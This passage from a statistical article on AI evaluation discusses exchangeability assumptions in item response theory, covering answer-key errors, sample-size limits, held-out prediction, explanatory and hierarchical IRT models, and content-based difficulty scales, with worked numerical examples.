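where θ is ability, d difficulty, s slope and σ the logistic function. They fitted each item once with h = 1, so that success becomes certain as ability rises, and once with h = 0, so that it becomes impossible. If the second version fits better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the answer key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

This happened for 874 items, about 5% of those Land and Bikel fitted. To check these flags, they used GPT-5.4 to assess other models' arguments for and against each key. It classified 81% of the flagged items as having a wrong key or no single best answer, against 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. In one of them, the response marked as better claimed that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Many errors came from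 mechanical labelling rules or from older datasets that developers had copied without checking.

A wrong answer key distorts ability estimates because it violates the assumption that ability helps on every item. It does not violate exchangeability, since the key can be part of V_j. Ability can also fail to help when the key is right. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that two experts answered correctly, yet the method flagged six of 165 items. Weaker models seemed to guess on these, while stronger ones agreed on a tempting wrong answer.

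The audit also found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores responses for use in training other models, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on preference benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. The Skywork model may have seen the benchmark labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. The response matrix does not show which explanation is right.

### How many models a check needs

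A permutation test cannot give a small p-value if there are few ways to permute the label. With three models from each of two families, there are 20 ways to assign the family labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. A larger table may not help. If 100 models come from six families, and the label describes how each family was trained, the evaluator has to permute the labels of whole families. If three families have each label, there are again only 20 assignments.

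Tests on single items need many models. Suppose models of equal ability solve an item with probability 0.8 in one family and 0.5 in another. An evaluator needs about 36 independent models per family to detect this difference 80% of the time at the 5% level. Testing 1,000 items with a correction for multiple tests raises the requirement to about 110 per family. Tests on a few dozen models may therefore find no significant DIF even if many items favour one family.

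Land and Bikel measured the effect of using fewer models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items had a wrong key. This fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven, slightly worse than the 75% from simply counting how many models disagreed with the key. They left out models whose results closely matched another model's, but acknowledge that the remaining models are still not independent.

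*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* checked whether slopes were stable by randomly splitting its models into two halves. On AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 28% of their slope in the other. On HarmBench, the figure was 38%. Putting prior distributions on the parameters raised these figures to 68% and 76%. When an item separates one set of models sharply, much of its slope may therefore be due to chance.

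### Predicting held-out results

Evaluators can also hide part of the table, fit a statistical model to the rest and predict the hidden part. Hiding single cells tests whether the response function describes known models on known items. Hiding whole rows tests whether the item parameters apply to other models, and hiding whole columns tests whether abilities apply to other items.

Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of cells. Their statistical model gave the actual results a geometric mean probability of 76%, compared with 71% using only each item's success rate and 65% using only the overall success rate. Their model therefore captures real differences between AI models. It fitted worst on the parts of the benchmarks where it found the most wrong answer keys.

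A good result of this kind is not evidence of exchangeability, because the evaluator chose the hidden cells at random, so they resemble the visible ones whatever the source of the data. A good IRT fit is not evidence either. The usual fitting methods ignore the order of the rows and columns, so a benchmark sorted from easy to hard fits exactly as well as a shuffled copy of it.

Hiding results by label is more informative than hiding them at random. Suppose that, for the 100 items whose success rate falls from 90% to 10%, we predict a model's score on 20 hidden items from its average on the other 80. If we hide 20 items at random, the prediction is typically off by about 13 percentage points. If we hide the last 20, we predict about 58% but the model's expected score is only 18%, and this 40-point error is evidence that position matters.

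The same comparison works for models. An evaluator can hide the ten newest models and compare the prediction error with the error for random sets of ten, or hide one family and compare its error with that of other families. If the newest models are much harder to predict than random ones, release date carries information that the fit doesn't capture. If they are not, the evaluator has some support for predicting the next few models, though a later model could still depart from the pattern.

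## What should be modelled when the symmetry fails?

If release date or model family helps to predict results, an analyst can include it in the statistical model and assume exchangeability only for the variation it leaves unexplained. This keeps most of the symmetry. When this is not enough, the analyst can assume exchangeability only within known groups, take item difficulty from a source outside the table, or stop making claims about a population of models.

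### Exchangeable residuals

Explanatory IRT treats abilities and difficulties as functions of known attributes. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces the approach from Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973, which explains an item's difficulty by its features, to the general framework that De Boeck and Wilson published in 2004. For a benchmark with dated items and several model families, one version is

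log-odds of success = θ_i − d_j + κ e_ij,

θ_i = μ_g(i) + β t_i + r_i,

d_j = δ τ_j + v_j.

Here μ_g(i) is the level of model i's family, t_i is the model's release date and τ_j is item j's publication date. The indicator e_ij is 1 if the item appeared before the model's training cutoff and 0 otherwise, so κ measures the advantage of possible exposure. The residuals r_i and v_j capture the variation that family and dates do not explain.

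The analyst assumes that the r_i are exchangeable across models and the v_j across items. The rows of two models with the same family, release date and cutoff can still be swapped, but not those of an old model and a new one. This approach requires the analyst to estimate more coefficients and choose the shape of each trend. A straight line may fit the results for the dates in the table but predict next year's poorly.

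Attributes can also depend on earlier results. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019) gives the example of the number of items a person has solved so far, which could enter the formula in the same way. This would suit an agent that keeps a memory between tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, work through a full example with data from METR, a research non-profit. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the AI completes half the time. The data cover 26 AIs and 228 tasks from 79 task families. Nguyen and Fithian treat the AIs as a fixed list and the tasks as random draws, with

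log-odds of success = a_i − b d_j,

d_j = f(log T_j) + ξ_F(j) + ε_j,

where a_i represents the AI's ability, b is a common slope and T_j is the time a skilled person needs. All tasks in a family share ξ_F(j), while ε_j belongs to one task. A further parameter allows repeated runs of one AI on one task to be correlated, which corresponds to the lasting part of W_ij in the Aldous-Hoover representation.

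METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with log T. Nguyen and Fithian estimated f from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than the linear one. With a linear f, the residuals would still have depended on T, so they would not have been exchangeable for anyone who knew the task lengths.

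Attributes of models work similarly. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied 6,612 checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Later checkpoints tend to be better, so the checkpoints are not exchangeable, but their departures from the line might be exchangeable. But each language model has its own line, so the method needs some results from a new model before it can predict the rest.

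Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, instead use the same slopes for all models and give each family its own random starting level:

θ_i = η_g(i) + β·x_i,

where x_i contains attributes such as the model's size and amount of training data. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of families grows. They also describe the families as a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families. The family levels η_g are thus exchangeable by assumption, and the stated uncertainty depends on that assumption.

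*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and its scaffold's. On SWE-bench Verified, this predicted results for model-scaffold combinations missing from the training data with an AUC of 0.930. Predicting from each task's average success rate gave 0.852, and an IRT model fitted to all the results gave 0.949. The method requires both the language model and the scaffold to appear elsewhere in the data. Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may no longer be additive as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

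### Models within families, items within subjects

An analyst who knows how the models or items are grouped, but has no useful attributes for them, can still assume a nested symmetry. Austin and Panchenko (2013), in *A hierarchical version of the de Finetti and Aldous-Hoover representations*, call an array hierarchically exchangeable if its distribution stays the same under every reordering that keeps groups together. The item clusters and model families in earlier sections are examples of such groups.

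For a single set of groups, the proof uses de Finetti's theorem at each level. If a family has infinitely many exchangeable models, their results are independent draws from a distribution specific to that family. These distributions are exchangeable across families, so the theorem applies to them too.

With groups on both axes, the result of model i of family g on item j of subject c is a function of nine independent uniform variables, one for each combination of levels:

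| | Whole test | Subject c | Item j of subject c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | α | V_c | V_cj |
| Family g | U_g | W_g,c | W_g,cj |
| Model i of family g | U_gi | W_gi,c | W_gi,cj |

For example, W_g,c could represent a family's particular strength in law, and W_g,cj could represent a fact that the family's training data happened to include. The theorem requires infinitely many families, models per family, subjects, and items per subject, but it does not restrict the function.

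Practical models keep only some of these variables. A testlet is a group of items that share something, such as a reading passage. The Rasch testlet model is

log-odds of success = θ_i − d_j + γ_i,c(j),

where γ_i,c(j) is model i's extra strength or weakness on the testlet that contains item j. This corresponds to W_gi,c, and to W_g,c if families differ. Suppose a model's ability equals the difficulty of two items in one testlet, and γ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The model solves each item with probability 0.5, but solves both with probability ½ (0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.30 instead of 0.25. The formula has no term for a single item that favours a whole family.

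Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, fitted this model to 17 language models that graded students' answers to science questions. Each student answer was an item, and the answers to one question formed a testlet. When Cong and colleagues refitted the model to data simulated from it, the estimated difficulties correlated at about 0.90 with those used in the simulation. When they split the real graders into two random halves, the two sets of estimated difficulties correlated at only 0.79. The 0.79 is better evidence about real graders, because the simulation assumes the model is correct. Even so, related language models could fall in both halves, and the formula does not account for model families.

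The bifactor model, which Hardy and colleagues preferred for the Open LLM Leaderboard, also has a slope for each factor:

log-odds of success = s_j G_i + q_j F_i,c(j) − d_j.

G_i is a general ability and F_i,c is specific to one benchmark. If every slope is 1, this is the testlet model. The specific factors are independent of each other, which makes sense if benchmarks are interchangeable. But the chat-template effect that Hardy and colleagues found links two particular benchmarks, IFEval and MuSR. An analyst can allow for this link by treating the six benchmarks as a fixed list and letting their factors correlate, but then the model gives no prediction for a seventh benchmark.

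An analysis can also combine nested groups with explanatory attributes. Hardy and colleagues estimated how performance rises with model size, allowing for differences between contributors and other groups. The slope had a reliability of 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores, which means it varied between groups by almost as much as its average size. Its reliability was 0.97 for the general factor.

Groups do not always form two separate hierarchies. *A Generalization of Hierarchical Exchangeability on Trees to Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a graph with one point for each index. An arrow from "family" to "model" means that the numbering of models can differ between families. The representation has one variable for every set of points that no arrow enters from outside. If the graph has only "model" and "item" and no arrow, the four such sets are the empty set,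 "model" alone, "item" alone, and both together, which correspond to α, U_i, V_j and W_ij respectively.

Suppose security testers write new attack prompts for each model family and give them to every model in that family. The graph has arrows from "family" to both "model" and "prompt", so

X_gij = f(α, U_g, U_gi, V_gj, W_gij).

Each prompt goes to only one family, so no variable describes a prompt's difficulty for all families. U_g therefore combines the family's resistance to attack with how hard its testers made the prompts. Giving some of the same prompts to every family would separate the two, but a larger table would not.

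### Difficulty from outside the table

All the statistical models above that estimate difficulty from results depend on which AI models are in the table. Another approach is to assign each item a difficulty based on its content and plot one AI model's success rate against that difficulty. This requires no symmetry between AI models, so a single row is enough, but items at the same difficulty level must be exchangeable for that AI model.

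Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics that rate an item's demands from 0 to 5 or more. For example, if Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, a question about where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, then estimated 18 abilities for each of 15 language models from how its success changed with each demand. The ratings predicted results on new tasks and benchmarks better than text embeddings or a fine-tuned model did.

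A 2026 proposal extends this to propensities, such as a tendency to take risks. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that both too much and too little of a propensity can cause failure. They give each item a lower limit l_j and an upper limit h_j, which GPT-4.1 reads off a rubric, and use

P(success) = A_j σ(s_j(θ − l_j)) σ(s_j(h_j − θ)),

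where σ is the logistic function and A_j makes the highest probability 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, this becomes the 2PL model. The formula might suit refusal, which some safety benchmarks reward and others penalise.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, builds the difficulty into the item. A model sees the start of a sequence, such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, and has to continue it. The pattern here is the Mediterranean countries in clockwise order. For a pattern p that continues the sequence x correctly, the cost in bits is

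−log₂ P(p | x) + log₂(number of tokens needed to carry it out),

where a small reference language model supplies the probability P. The item's difficulty is the lowest cost among all such patterns. A search can miss the cheapest pattern, so in practice the figure is an upper bound. The method can produce new items on demand, including items that no current model can solve. IRT cannot estimate the difficulty of such items from results, since every result would be a failure.

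Across 12 language models, difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success, and the resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is good agreement for a scale that does not use the models' results. But the test covers only sequences, and another reference model could assign different difficulties. A high score is not evidence of skill at software engineering without a separate comparison.

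Predicting difficulty from content is harder for agent tasks. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) predicted difficulty on 17 agent benchmarks from task descriptions and language models' uncertainty about them, in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*. The predictions had a rank correlation with difficulties estimated from results of 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when the benchmark was unseen. Krsteski and Meyer did not test the rubrics of Zhou and colleagues, so these results are evidence against the features they used, not against every content-based scale.

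Krsteski and Meyer also show that AUC can hide poor estimates of difficulty. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because agents differ in ability. Ge and colleagues predicted difficulty from features such as a task's solution and tests, and compared their method with a baseline that ignores differences between tasks. On new SWE-bench Verified tasks, AUC rose from 0.718 with the baseline to 0.841 with their method, so the features carried information about difficulty. When SWE-bench Pro was entirely new to the method, its best AUC was 0.696, far below the 0.913 of an IRT model fitted to all the results.

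These scales are safer to use as attributes in explanatory IRT, with a residual v_j for each item. The variance of the residuals measures how much of the variation in item difficulty the scales leave unexplained. Large residuals are also worth inspecting. Krsteski and Meyer suggest that an unexpectedly hard task may be impossible or wrongly scored, and an unexpectedly easy one may be familiar from training.

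### Accuracy without a population of models

An evaluator who only wants fixed-benchmark accuracy needs no symmetry between models or items. If a model attempts each of n items K times and has probability p_j of solving item j, the standard error of its average score is

√[Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j)/K] / n.

This assumes that the runs are independent and the model does not change between them. It takes K times as much computation, and the result applies only to these items.

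Random sampling extends the claim to a defined pool of items. If the evaluator draws n of N items at random, the column symmetry holds by design, whatever the order, dates or difficulties in the pool. With one run per item, the standard error for the model's accuracy on the pool is approximately

√[(1 − n/N) S²/n],

where S² is the variance of the results across the pool. The evaluator does not have to assume anything about other models, but has to define the pool before drawing from it.

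An evaluator can sample some items more heavily than others if the estimate corrects for it. Suppose a pool has 8,000 easy and 2,000 hard items, and a model solves them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. The evaluator draws 100 of each to learn more about the hard ones. The plain average would be about 70%, but weighting the two groups by their shares of the pool, 0.8 and 0.2, gives the correct 82%, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

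Sampling items at random from a pool does not make the pool representative of real work, or remove contamination if the pool is public. A program that generates new items avoids a fixed pool size, but the conclusion then covers only items that the program could generate. Evaluators could also draw models at random from a register, which would support claims about the register's average but not about models that do not exist yet.

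### Dated items and three model families

Suppose a table has 12 models, four from each of three families, and 900 items, 300 from each year from 2024 to 2026. To keep the arithmetic simple, all items from one year are equally hard. The newest models in each family have these success rates:

| Family | Training cutoff | 2024 items | 2025 items | 2026 items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | End of 2024 | 88% | 62% | 50% | 67% |
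| B | End of 2025 | 88% | 82% | 50% | 73% |
| C | End of 2023 | 62% | 50% | 38% | 50% |

B's lead over A comes entirely from 2025 items, which only B could have seen in training. An analyst who treats all the items as exchangeable would still rank B above A and expect B to solve 73% of new items.

The explanatory model at the start of this section separates exposure from difficulty. C has seen none of the items, so the fall in its log-odds from 0.5 to 0 to −0.5 reflects difficulty alone, and δ is 0.5 a year. A's log-odds fall by 1.5 between 2024 and 2025, when its exposure ends, and B's fall by the same amount one year later. Each fall is 1.0 more than C's in the same year, so κ, the effect of exposure, is 1.0. A and B are equally able, because both would have log-odds of 1.0 on unseen 2024 items.

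This conclusion assumes that no family has a special strength in one year's items. If family B happened to be good at the topics of 2025, the table would look the same. An older B model with an earlier cutoff could help distinguish such a strength from exposure. If all three families had the same cutoff, exposure and difficulty would be impossible to separate without outside information about difficulty.

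To choose between the current A and B models, the analyst can avoid these assumptions by using only the 2026 items, which neither model has seen. Both score 50%, with a standard error of 2.9 points each. If the 2026 items fall into subjects, a testlet term would widen these error bars. Predicting A's score on 2027 items requires the trend again. If difficulty keeps rising at the same rate, A's log-odds will be −0.5, a success rate of 38%.

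A model from a fourth family is much harder to predict. The three families' log-odds on unseen 2024 items are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If families are independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the fourth is

0.83 ± 4.30 × 0.29 × √(1 + 1/3), or −0.60 to 2.27.

On unseen 2026 items, this corresponds to a success rate between 17% and 78%. The interval is this wide even with perfect knowledge of the three existing families, so adding items would not narrow it. The analyst would need results from more families to do that.
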